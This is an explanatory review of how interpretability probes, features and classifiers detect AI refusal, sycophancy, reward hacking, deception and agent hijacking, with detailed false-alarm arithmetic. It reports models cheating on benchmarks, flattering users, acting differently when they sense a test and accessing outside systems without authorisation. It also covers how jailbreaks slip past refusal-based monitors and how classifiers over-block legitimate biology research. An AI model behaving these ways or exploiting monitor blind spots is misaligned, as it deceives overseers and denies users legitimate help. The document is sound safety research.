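Researchers often look for refusal by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, subtracts the average activation over 450 harmless prompts from the average over 450 harmful ones to get the "refusal direction". But a well-behaved model refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones, so this direction could equally represent the harmfulness of the request.

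In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by including harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. The researchers explain the method in an online post of the same title.

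Steering along either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates can't distinguish the two. The researchers therefore added a question to each harmless instruction that asked whether the instruction could cause harm, and had the model reply "Certainly" or "No". Without steering, the model answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

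The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger refusals, since a direction that only promoted words of refusal would not produce "Certainly". The second is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement, because the direction may only promote words such as "No", which was already the answer. A commenter on the post objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may work at a shallow level, by directly eliciting words of refusal.

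*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a similar separation in another model, GPT-OSS. The harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.16, where 0 means the directions are at right angles and 1 means they are the same.

The difference between the harmfulness and refusal signals matters most when monitoring for misuse. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal without changing the model's internal representation of the request as harmful. A monitor based on refusal would miss these attacks. Their detector, Latent Guard, uses the harmfulness signal instead. On prompts that use persuasion to get around safety training, it was 75% accurate with the model Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. Training a model to accept harmful instructions also had little effect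 on its harmfulness signal.

However, the harmfulness directions varied more across risk categories than the refusal directions did, so a direction found with prompts about violence needs to be tested again on fraud. Even a perfect reading of the request doesn't reveal the user's purpose, because any feature computed from the words is the same for an attacker and a student who type the same request.

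### Labelling a whole domain

Covering a whole domain takes many features. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and released labels for 1,758 features in four domains: pornography, politics, violence and terror.

To find candidate features, they collected 10,000 queries on these subjects and had a language model rewrite each one to remove the sensitive concept while changing as little else as possible. They calculated each feature's precision and recall, with the original queries as positives and the harmless rewrites as negatives, and kept the features that passed a threshold on both measures.

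A language model then wrote the labels, and another used each label to predict where its feature would be active. Predicting activity for eight segments of a query instead of for every token cut the cost by about 55%, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.8 with the token-level ones. To check the automatic scores, people marked the activations of 200 randomly chosen features token by token.

The labels varied in quality. For the best of three labelling models, the average correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.33. About 80% of its labels scored above 0.2, the minimum at which the researchers considered a feature's behaviour interpretable to humans.

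The number of features found also depends heavily on the SAE. In one layer, an SAE with 200 active features per token yielded 1,160 safety features, one with 20 yielded 366, and one with 2,000 yielded none. The total of 1,758 therefore doesn't measure how many safety concepts the model has.

One case study shows how such features can fail as detectors. The researchers gave the model only the addresses of 20 adult websites and asked for each site's main function. Three features tracked the model's answers fairly closely, but two responded to patterns in the addresses and only one to their meaning. All three were barely active on the address of OnlyFans, although the model confidently classed it as an adult site.

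The method for choosing features is also limited because it selects features that track the sensitive subject, which each rewritten query leaves out. A news report about a bombing and a threat to carry one out both contain violence, so the method could select a feature that responds the same way to both. Such a feature is enough for sorting text by topic, but not for flagging dangerous users. Weng and colleagues ran steering experiments on only some of the features and describe their evidence as mainly correlational.

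### Giving in, agreeing and flattering

Sycophancy is harder to label from the text alone, because a sycophantic answer can be identical to a sincere one. If a user says that Canberra is the capital of Australia and the model agrees, the answer may come from what the model learned in training, or the model may be repeating whatever the user says.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether models represent such cases differently. Let c be the user's claim, y the model's answer and y* the correct answer. They defined three behaviours:

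- *Sycophantic agreement:* the model repeats a false claim (y = c, but c ≠ y*).
- *Genuine agreement:* the model repeats a true claim (y = c = y*).
- *Sycophantic praise:* the model flatters the user, whether or not the claim is true.

If a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5, and the model agrees and calls the user brilliant, the reply counts as both sycophantic agreement and praise. To rule out cases where the model agreed because it didn't know the answer, the researchers kept only questions that it answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion.

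The study used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts, and found a direction for each behaviour by subtracting the average activation without it from the average with it. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout. In the middle layers, the directions separated genuine from sycophantic agreement with an AUROC above 0.97.

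The researchers then steered the model with each direction, to raise sycophantic agreement and praise and to lower genuine agreement. For each direction, the table shows the change in the intended behaviour and the larger of the changes in the other two, in percentage points averaged over layers.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Intended change | Largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 |
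| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 |

Each behaviour could be changed with much smaller effects on the other two. In later layers, removing the directions for one behaviour made that behaviour undetectable but left the others detectable. In early layers, removing the directions for genuine agreement also made sycophantic agreement harder to detect, which fits a shared signal for agreement of any kind.

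This is strong evidence against a single sycophancy mechanism, but it doesn't establish what the sycophantic-agreement direction represents. In these tests, sycophantic and genuine agreement differ in whether the repeated claim is true, so a direction for "this statement is false" might also separate them. Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the relation to honesty and deception is open. False answers that contradict the user would be good hard negatives, since a falsehood feature should be active on them and a sycophancy feature should be inactive.

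The separation was weaker in harder tests. One used questions about common misconceptions, such as what lies under Denver Airport. Before steering, Qwen3-30B endorsed the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its answers. Steering sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed the others, and the ratio for genuine agreement was 2.9. In this test, the researchers did not check whether the model knew the answers, so it may sometimes have agreed out of ignorance.

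Another test used conversations in which a user sticks to a false belief over several turns. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, while steering towards genuine agreement made it give in 0.02 turns earlier. But the two kinds of steering increased the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively. Counting changes of position is therefore a poor measure of sycophancy, because a model can also change its answer at random or in response to a good argument.

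Researchers could control for random changes by asking the model the same question repeatedly without any opinion from the user. If the model gives a particular wrong answer in 4% of those runs, and in 12% of runs where the user suggests that answer, only the 8-percentage-point difference is evidence of the user's influence.

Praise needs separate testing too. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), by several of the same researchers, found that most sycophantic praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work. A model can do this while rejecting the user's factual claims, so Templeton and colleagues' sycophantic-praise feature, which made Claude call a user a genius, is not evidence of a detector for giving in. These three behaviours also don't cover everything people call sycophancy, such as the undesirable validation that OpenAI's researchers studied. A developer who steers against "sycophancy"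 has to measure each form and check that the model still agrees with users who are right.

### Gaming the grader

Reward hacking means meeting a task's measure of success without doing what the developers intended, for example by finding the answer key or exploiting a bug in the grading program. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes for detecting this from activations. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

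Its researchers tested three open-source models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50–96% of the runs. The typical cases they describe include copying a solution from memory when the instructions required the model to solve the problem itself, recognising that it is being tested, and reasoning about hidden tests. The last two are more ambiguous, since a careful programmer also thinks about what hidden tests might cover. The rate therefore depends on how the labeller distinguishes thinking about the grader from exploiting it.

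The researchers found a direction for reward hacking by taking two groups of simple synthetic code examples and subtracting one group's average activation from the other's. They then searched internet text for the passages that activated the direction most strongly. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests, and another was about an AI that cheated at converting aerial photographs into maps by hiding information in the image.

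These passages suggest that the direction isn't specific to code. But they are about gaming a measure, and their writers weren't cheating, so an alarm based on the direction might go off when a user asks the model to explain such a case, or when an agent reports a flaw in its own test. A signal that accompanies cheating also doesn't establish that the model, as the title puts it, "knows" it is cheating. That would require evidence that the model represents its own action as a breach of what the developers wanted.

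Goodfire reports that the probes catch cases missed by language models that monitor the written reasoning, and that they generalise well beyond their training data. To judge how well the probes generalise, someone monitoring agents needs their recall at a fixed false-positive rate, in environments that the developers left out of training. Precision would be misleading here, because if 96% of runs contain hacking, a detector that flags every run has a precision of 96%. Showing that the probes catch cases the language models miss also requires ground truth from a source other than those models.

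Audits of the same benchmark show how much that ground truth can vary. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study published by the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. An audit of all 1,518 runs found that 37.1% of successes involved cheating when the prompt didn't include an instruction against it. On average, the models passed 41.5% of their attempts but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Earlier audits had reported cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. The audits covered different models and did not all use the same denominator, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

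Some of the difference may also come from the definition. Kouremetis counts searching the internet for a published solution as cheating, but only some of the prompts forbade it. Without that rule, an agent may take searching for a legitimate way to do the task. Under the strictest prompt, the rate of attempted cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, and the remaining cases are easier to label because the agent had been told the rules. A reviewer can check the logs to see whether it opened a forbidden file or looked up the answer, but can't tell from them whether it copied a solution from memory, which is harder to distinguish from having learned how to solve the problem.

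### A separate test for each label

The tests for each label follow from what it is most likely to be mistaken for.

| Label | Likely confusion | Hard negatives | Source of ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge | The general topic, or a low quiz score taken for ignorance | Ordinary medical questions, history, news and safety advice | Expert review of what the model can explain; relearning tests after unlearning |
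| Harmful request | The model's refusal | Harmless requests that the model refuses, paired with harmful ones that it accepts | Human judgement of the request, made without seeing the reply |
| Sycophantic agreement | Sincere agreement, ignorance, falsehood or random changes | True claims by the user; wrong answers that contradict the user; changes of mind after a good argument | Known facts, plus repeated neutral questions to establish what the model would otherwise answer |
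| Sycophantic praise | Agreement, or praise that the work deserves | Warm but accurate feedback; agreement without compliments | Independent ratings of the user's work |
| Reward hacking | Discussion of cheating, permitted shortcuts or honest failure | Explanations of known exploits; test files edited at the user's request; ordinary debugging | Explicit task rules, logs of the agent's actions and a check that it completed the intended task |

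## How many alarms are false when the behaviour is rare?

An operator can trust a detector's measured error rates if the test used good hard negatives and sound ground truth. But the operator also needs to know what share of alarms will be true, which depends on how common the behaviour is. The behaviour is usually far more common in test sets than in ordinary use.

### From error rates to precision

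Let π be the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. Among N conversations, πN are true cases, and the detector flags πNR of them. The other (1 − π)N are harmless, and it flags (1 − π)NF of those. Precision is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms, and N cancels out:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose an operator uses a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate to monitor a million conversations, 100 of which contain the behaviour. The detector raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so by Bayes' rule its precision is 0.94%. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each alarm would need about 840 hours to find the 95 true cases.

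Raising recall hardly helps, because even perfect recall would add only five true alarms. For half the alarms to be true, the detector could raise only 95 false ones, a false-positive rate of 95/999,900, or about 0.0095%. The table gives precision for other combinations, with recall fixed at 95%.

| Base rate | 1% false-positive rate | 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.01% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
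| 1 in 100 | 49.0% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 48.7% | 90.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.7% | 48.7% |

When the behaviour becomes ten times rarer, the false-positive rate has to fall about tenfold to keep precision the same. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare the behaviour is. The deception probes trained on FIBS had excellent AUROCs on some tests, but most of their recall figures were measured at a 2% false-positive rate. At that rate, if one conversation in 10,000 contained a lie, precision would be only 0.5% even with perfect recall.

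### A test with rare attacks

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured this effect for agents hijacked by instructions that an attacker planted in something they read, such as an email. The detectors score the record of the agent's tool calls rather than its activations, but the arithmetic is the same. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples in the eleven earlier evaluations that the researchers examined, and none of those evaluations varied that share.

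The researchers tested their detectors on 831 attacked and 825 harmless sessions from a synthetic benchmark. They then used the formula above to calculate what the precision would be if only 2% of sessions were attacks.

| What the detector uses | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour, such as the number of calls | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
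| General behaviour and which tools the agent called | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| General behaviour and the order of the calls | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| A Llama model's judgement of each action | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |

About 80% of the second detector's alarms would be true on the test set, where half of the sessions are attacks. At a 2% attack rate, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every true one. At a 0.1% attack rate, only 0.4% of its alarms would be true.

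Precision also depends on the kind of harmless sessions in the data. The second detector flagged 11.8% of the plainly harmless sessions and 38.7% of the hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were of the plain kind and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A reported precision is therefore hard to interpret without both the base rate and a description of the harmless examples.

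### More checks, more false alarms

An agent may take hundreds of steps on one task, and an operator may check each step. If each check has a false-positive rate q and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With a false alarm rate of 1% per step, a harmless task of 100 steps has a 63% chance of setting off at least one false alarm. Similarly, if an operator monitors each conversation for 20 different labels, each with a 1% false alarm rate, 18% of harmless conversations would set off at least one.

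Errors on neighbouring steps are unlikely to be independent. An agent that spends 30 steps repairing a security flaw may trigger the same false alarm at every step. If the false alarm rate per step stays at 1%, positive correlation makes a task less likely to set off any false alarms. In the extreme case where all 100 steps of a task give the same result, the task has only a 1% chance of setting off false alarms, but if it does, it sets off 100.

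*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) treats k correlated checks as roughly k/(2τ) independent ones, where τ measures how long the correlation lasts. If τ is about five steps, the 100 steps count as about 10 checks, and the chance of a false alarm is about 10%. Pollanen also writes that correlation between the people being screened makes at least one false alert more likely, but this is true only if the correlation comes with a higher error rate for each person. At a fixed error rate, correlation makes at least one false alert less likely.

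An operator could instead wait until the detector has flagged several steps. If errors are independent and occur on 1% of harmless steps, the chance of at least three flags in 100 harmless steps is about 8%. Waiting helps less when errors cluster, because one misunderstanding can produce all three flags. Even a rule that looks very strict can produce many false alarms when it is applied to many people. In Pollanen's example, a surveillance system compares each person with 1,000 indicators and flags anyone who matches at least 15. If innocent people match each indicator 0.5% of the time, the system would flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people.

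A probe that reads every token makes many more checks than one that reads every step. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes for requests to help with cyberattacks. The test data included harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that used the highest moving average of its token scores flagged 13.55% of these prompts. One that averaged its scores over the whole prompt flagged only 0.5%, but missed 99.13% of the attacks hidden in long prompts because the harmless text diluted the signal. The researchers selected a probe that uses the highest weighted average from any ten-token window. It flagged 1.23% of the harmless long prompts and missed 3.03% of the attacks.

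In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) dealt with the same problem in a probe for Claude. Their system checks an answer while the model is writing it, and a single flag blocks the rest of the answer. They trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens so that one stray high score wouldn't be enough to block the answer.

### Which harmless conversations?

Most ordinary chat looks nothing like an attack or a lie, so a detector can easily classify it as harmless. A low false-positive rate on recipes and travel plans is weak evidence that a deception monitor will rarely flag novelists, or that a misuse monitor will rarely flag biologists. These users' harmless requests share words, topics and sometimes methods with harmful ones.

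The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests. It flagged 6.71% of harmless security questions, such as a request to explain how a historical data breach worked, and 11.48% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

This difference barely shows in an overall average. Suppose 2% of a service's traffic consists of security questions and the rest is ordinary coding. At the rates above, the overall false-positive rate is 0.82%, only slightly higher than for coding alone. But security questions account for 16% of false alarms. If errors were independent, a security worker who asked 20 such questions would have a 75% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 13% for a programmer who made 20 coding requests. An operator should therefore measure the rate separately for each group of users whose work resembles the behaviour.

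### Setting the threshold

When the behaviour is rare, almost all live traffic is harmless, so the share of traffic that a detector flags is close to its false-positive rate. In the example of a million conversations, the detector flags 1.009% of traffic and its false-positive rate is 1%. An operator can therefore set a threshold without labelling any conversations, by raising it until the detector produces no more alarms than reviewers can handle.

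Live traffic is better than a public dataset for estimating the false alarm rate. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two earlier systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's traffic, the two systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%.

But a threshold chosen this way controls only the number of alarms. Abbasi and colleagues tested their detectors in subject areas where all the tools were new. With its old threshold, the detector that used behaviour and tools flagged between 50% and 72% of the harmless sessions. They then set a new threshold using 200 unlabelled sessions, which reduced the average share flagged to between 22% and 31%. When they reset the threshold in the same way for the detector that used the order of the calls, assuming a 2% attack rate, its recall fell to between 12% and 27%, so an operator would see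 a manageable number of alarms but miss most of the attacks.

Any threshold trades false alarms against missed cases, so developers must decide how much each kind of error matters. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary requests a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5 and false alarms on security look-alikes a weight of 2. They chose these weights because attacks are very rare and they considered occasional false alarms on look-alikes acceptable. They also report results with a weight of 1 for missed attacks, and the table compares the two weights for missed attacks using the design they selected.

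| Result on test prompts | Missed attacks weighted 5 | Missed attacks weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 11.48% | 1.64% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.25% | 39.38% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.46% | 69.61% |

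The second choice would be much better for security workers, but the probe would miss about twice as many short attacks. Even then, if one request in 10,000 were a short attack and the rest were ordinary coding, only about 4% of the requests the probe flagged would be attacks.

### Adding a stronger reviewer

A probe that uses little compute can screen everything and pass only suspicious cases to a more accurate reviewer, such as a large language model or a person. In the example, the probe passes on 95 true cases and 9,999 false ones. If the reviewer confirms 90% of the true cases and 1% of the false ones, about 86 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, and precision rises from under 1% to 46%. The reviewer also rejects about nine true cases that the probe had caught.

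This calculation can easily be too optimistic, because the only harmless cases the reviewer sees are those the probe wrongly flagged. If these are hard for the reviewer too, and it wrongly confirms 10% of them, about 1,000 false alarms remain and precision is 8%. The reviewer's error rate therefore has to be measured on cases the probe has flagged, not on ordinary traffic.

Google's version has two thresholds. The probe clears prompts below the lower one, flags those above the upper one and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. By sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini, Kramár and colleagues got a lower weighted error than with either method alone. Another combination also had a lower error than Gemini alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of having Gemini read everything. The uncertainty in these estimates is large. Gemini was also worse than the probe on look-alikes, flagging 14.09% of the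 harmless security questions and 19.67% of the longer conversations. These mistakes count for little in the weighted error, so the combination could do better overall without helping security workers. The paper's findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

Cunningham and colleagues tested their system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. They ran it as a shadow deployment, alongside the live service but without affecting users. A linear probe read the model's activations as the model wrote, and the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier, built from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system combined both outputs into a final score and would have refused 0.05% of the traffic. It used about a fortieth as much compute as a single large classifier that read every exchange.

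The paper contrasts the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first system in 2025. However, its own comparison of four systems gives 0.073% for the previous generation, and 0.038% and 0.036% for two intermediate designs. The final system therefore refused slightly more than the intermediate ones, and its main gains were in reducing computation and resisting attacks. People paid to break it spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, but none found an attack that got detailed answers to all eight test questions about weapons. The researchers also noted that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

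A refusal rate of 0.05% means that the system refuses 500 out of a million exchanges. Precision is the share of those 500 that are harmful, which the refusal rate alone doesn't determine. If the million exchanges included 100 harmful ones and the system refused 95 of them, its precision would be 19%. If they included only one, its precision could be at most 0.2%.

### Estimating very low rates

Researchers need many harmless examples to show that a false-positive rate is very low. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent examples is (1 − f)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, so a detector with no false alarms in n examples has a rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. An operator would need about 31,600 harmless conversations without a false alarm to show that the rate is below the 0.0095% needed for even odds.

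One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested, a simple text classifier, raised no false alarms on the 825 harmless sessions. Its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.4%. At that rate, if one session in 10,000 were an attack, only about 2% of its alarms might be real attacks. The 0.4% upper limit also applies only to data like the test data. The classifier had largely learned the templates used to generate the synthetic benchmark, and its AUROC on a second benchmark was 0.52, close to chance.

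Hard negatives are particularly scarce because experts have to write or check them. Kramár and colleagues report percentages for harmless security conversations that are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests they used only 61 such conversations. The 11.48% would then be 7 of 61, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 22%.

The base rate is usually unknown as well. In principle, an operator can work it out from the share of traffic that the detector flags, A, by rearranging A = πR + (1 − π)F:

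π = (A − F) / (R − F)

In the example, A is 1.0094%, which gives the correct base rate of 0.01%. But if the operator estimates the false-positive rate, F, as 1.01% instead of 1%, the formula gives a negative base rate. When the behaviour is this rare, even that small error in F is larger than the amount all the true cases add to A.

Reviewing a random sample of alarms gives a better estimate of precision. If reviewers read 500 of the 10,094 alarms and find five true cases, precision is about 1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3% to 2.3%. Missed cases are much harder to count. If reviewers read 3,000 random conversations that the detector did not flag and find no true cases, the rate among unflagged conversations could be as high as one in 1,000. The detector could therefore have missed up to about 990 cases in the million conversations, about ten times the number of true cases in the example.

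Investigations can show that misuse happens without showing how common it is. Anthropic (2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, cyberattacks and biological misuse. To estimate a base rate from such cases, an operator needs to know how much traffic it searched and how many cases it missed.

The operator also needs to know which traffic the detector checked. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons classifiers did not run on about 133 million exchanges with outside contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging. Error rates measured on the remaining traffic do not cover these exchanges.

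### Effects on legitimate users

The best-documented effects of misuse alarms on researchers come from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the misuse classifiers as smaller AI systems and doesn't say that they read activations, so the case shows how such alarms can hinder researchers but doesn't test labelled features.

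Anthropic launched the model with a classifier that sent almost all biology queries to a less capable model. It expected many false positives but accepted them because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and the alternative was to delay the whole release by weeks or months. In August 2026, it retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses. In its own tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%, mostly helping people with health and educational questions.

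Fable 5 still redirected requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that it wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Some of these redirections don't count as false positives under Anthropic's rules, because the classifier is meant to block research that could serve either medicine or weapons. A virologist working on a vaccine loses the same help whether or not the redirection counts as a false positive, so a developer could report a very low false-positive rate even if its model were unusable for an entire profession.

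One remedy is to treat verified users differently. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to several other Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. If verification works, harmful requests should be rarer in this group, so an even larger share of alarms would be false at a threshold suited to the general public. But the developer has to check who people are, and an attacker who passes the check faces weaker safeguards.

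Fortune (2026) reported that AI researchers also sharply criticised Fable 5's restrictions on work to develop advanced language models, which Anthropic had not made visible to users. The company apologised and said it would make the restrictions visible, but warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Hidden interventions also leave a developer with less evidence about false alarms, because users can't report the ones they don't know about.

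Independent evaluators had trouble even when the information was available. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's coding tool recorded a switch to the weaker model in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model did each task. If they didn't, false alarms on harmless test questions could lower the score they reported for Fable 5.

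## How much weight can a labelled feature carry in an audit?

An operator who monitors live traffic can count false alarms and adjust the threshold. An auditor has to reach a conclusion about one model, often before its release, so mistakes don't average out over many cases. Large dictionaries of labelled features make it especially easy to mistake a feature that matches a suspicious answer by chance for the explanation, or to take an inactive "deception" feature as a sign that the model is honest.

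### Chance matches in a large dictionary

Suppose an auditor has 20 transcripts, 10 of which contain a lie by the model, and searches for SAE features that were active only in those 10. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that 100,000 features were each active in exactly 10 of the 20 transcripts, and that none is related to lying. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 transcripts from 20, so each feature has a 1 in 184,756 chance of matching the lies perfectly. If the features are independent, there is a 42% chance that at least one matches perfectly.

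Near matches are much more common. About 55 of the 100,000 features would be active in at least nine of the lies and at most one honest transcript. If 2% of labels mention secrecy, fraud or something else that suits a story about lying, there is a 67% chance that at least one of those 55 has such a label. A reader of the audit report can't tell that the feature came from a search through 100,000.

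The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false match by the number of features tested, m:

threshold = 0.05 / m = 0.05 / 100,000 = 1 in 2 million

Even a perfect match on 20 transcripts fails this test. The auditor would need at least 12 transcripts with lies and 12 honest ones, where the probability of a perfect match by chance is 1 in 2.7 million. The auditor has to count every feature searched in m, including those in other layers and other SAEs.

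Bonferroni guards against even one false match, which suits a report that will name a particular feature. An auditor who only wants a list of features to investigate can use the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For each feature, the auditor calculates a p-value, the chance that an unrelated feature would match at least as well, and sorts these from smallest to largest. The auditor then finds the largest k for which

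p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq / m

and keeps the first k features. Here q is the share of false matches that the auditor will accept on average. With q = 10% and 100,000 features, a list of 20 requires the 20th p-value to be at most 0.00002. The guarantee holds for independent features and for some kinds of positive correlation.

SAE features often activate together, so a shuffling test is safer. The auditor randomly reassigns the labels "lie" and "honest" among the transcripts, repeats the whole search and records the best match. After 1,000 repetitions, the original best match is notable only if it beats at least 95% of the shuffled ones. Alternatively, the auditor can use the old transcripts to choose a few candidate features and then test them on new transcripts. With three candidates, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold only from 5% to 1.7%.

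These corrections deal only with chance. If the model lied only to customers, a feature for sales talk could pass all of them.

### When the deception feature is silent

The weight of a silent feature depends on how often it would have been active if the model were deceptive. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model deceives its users. In testing, the "deception" feature would be active for 30% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. If it stays inactive, Bayes' rule gives

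P(deceptive | silent) = (0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 7.6%

Finding the feature inactive has barely changed the suspicion that the model is deceptive, whereas finding it active would have raised the suspicion to 40%. If the feature were active in 95% of deceptive models, finding it inactive would lower the suspicion to about 0.6%. But the deception features that DeLeeuw and colleagues examined were inactive during most of a model's lies, and an SAE may have no feature for the kind of deception in question. Checking ten more deception features adds little if they all miss the same cases.

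Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). Transcript searches have the same weakness. In 2026, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude might have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test, and reported three incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, and a fourth incident turned up among them in August.

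### Suppressing evaluation awareness

Good behaviour in a test is also weak evidence if the model detects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. When Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 against its internal representations of being tested, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%.

The increase suggests that the original score made the model look safer than it was. Attributing the increase to evaluation awareness requires the usual comparison with random directions. Even then, 8% does not estimate how often the model misbehaves with real users, because they talk to the unsteered model.

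For the later Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic derived the steering direction by subtracting activations on a matched control prompt from those on a prompt stating that the model was being tested. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes similar work on Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic looked for unspoken evaluation awareness in the activations and studied whether suppressing it changed the model's behaviour.

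### Translating activations into text

The Opus 4.6 audit also used a newer tool that needs no dictionary of labelled features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser V receives a single activation h and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor R receives only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

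loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The researchers report the share of variance explained, which they calculate by dividing the loss by the activations' average squared distance from their mean and subtracting that ratio from 1. If the loss is 0.3 and the average squared distance is 1, the natural language autoencoder (NLA) explains 70% of the variance. Theirs reached 60–80%.

This training rewards text that helps the reconstructor, whether or not the text is true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. The explanations therefore get some of their style from Claude's guesses about how models think. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural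 Language Autoencoders* (2026), has the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", but the training doesn't guarantee that the text describes Claude's thoughts accurately.

### Checking the explanations

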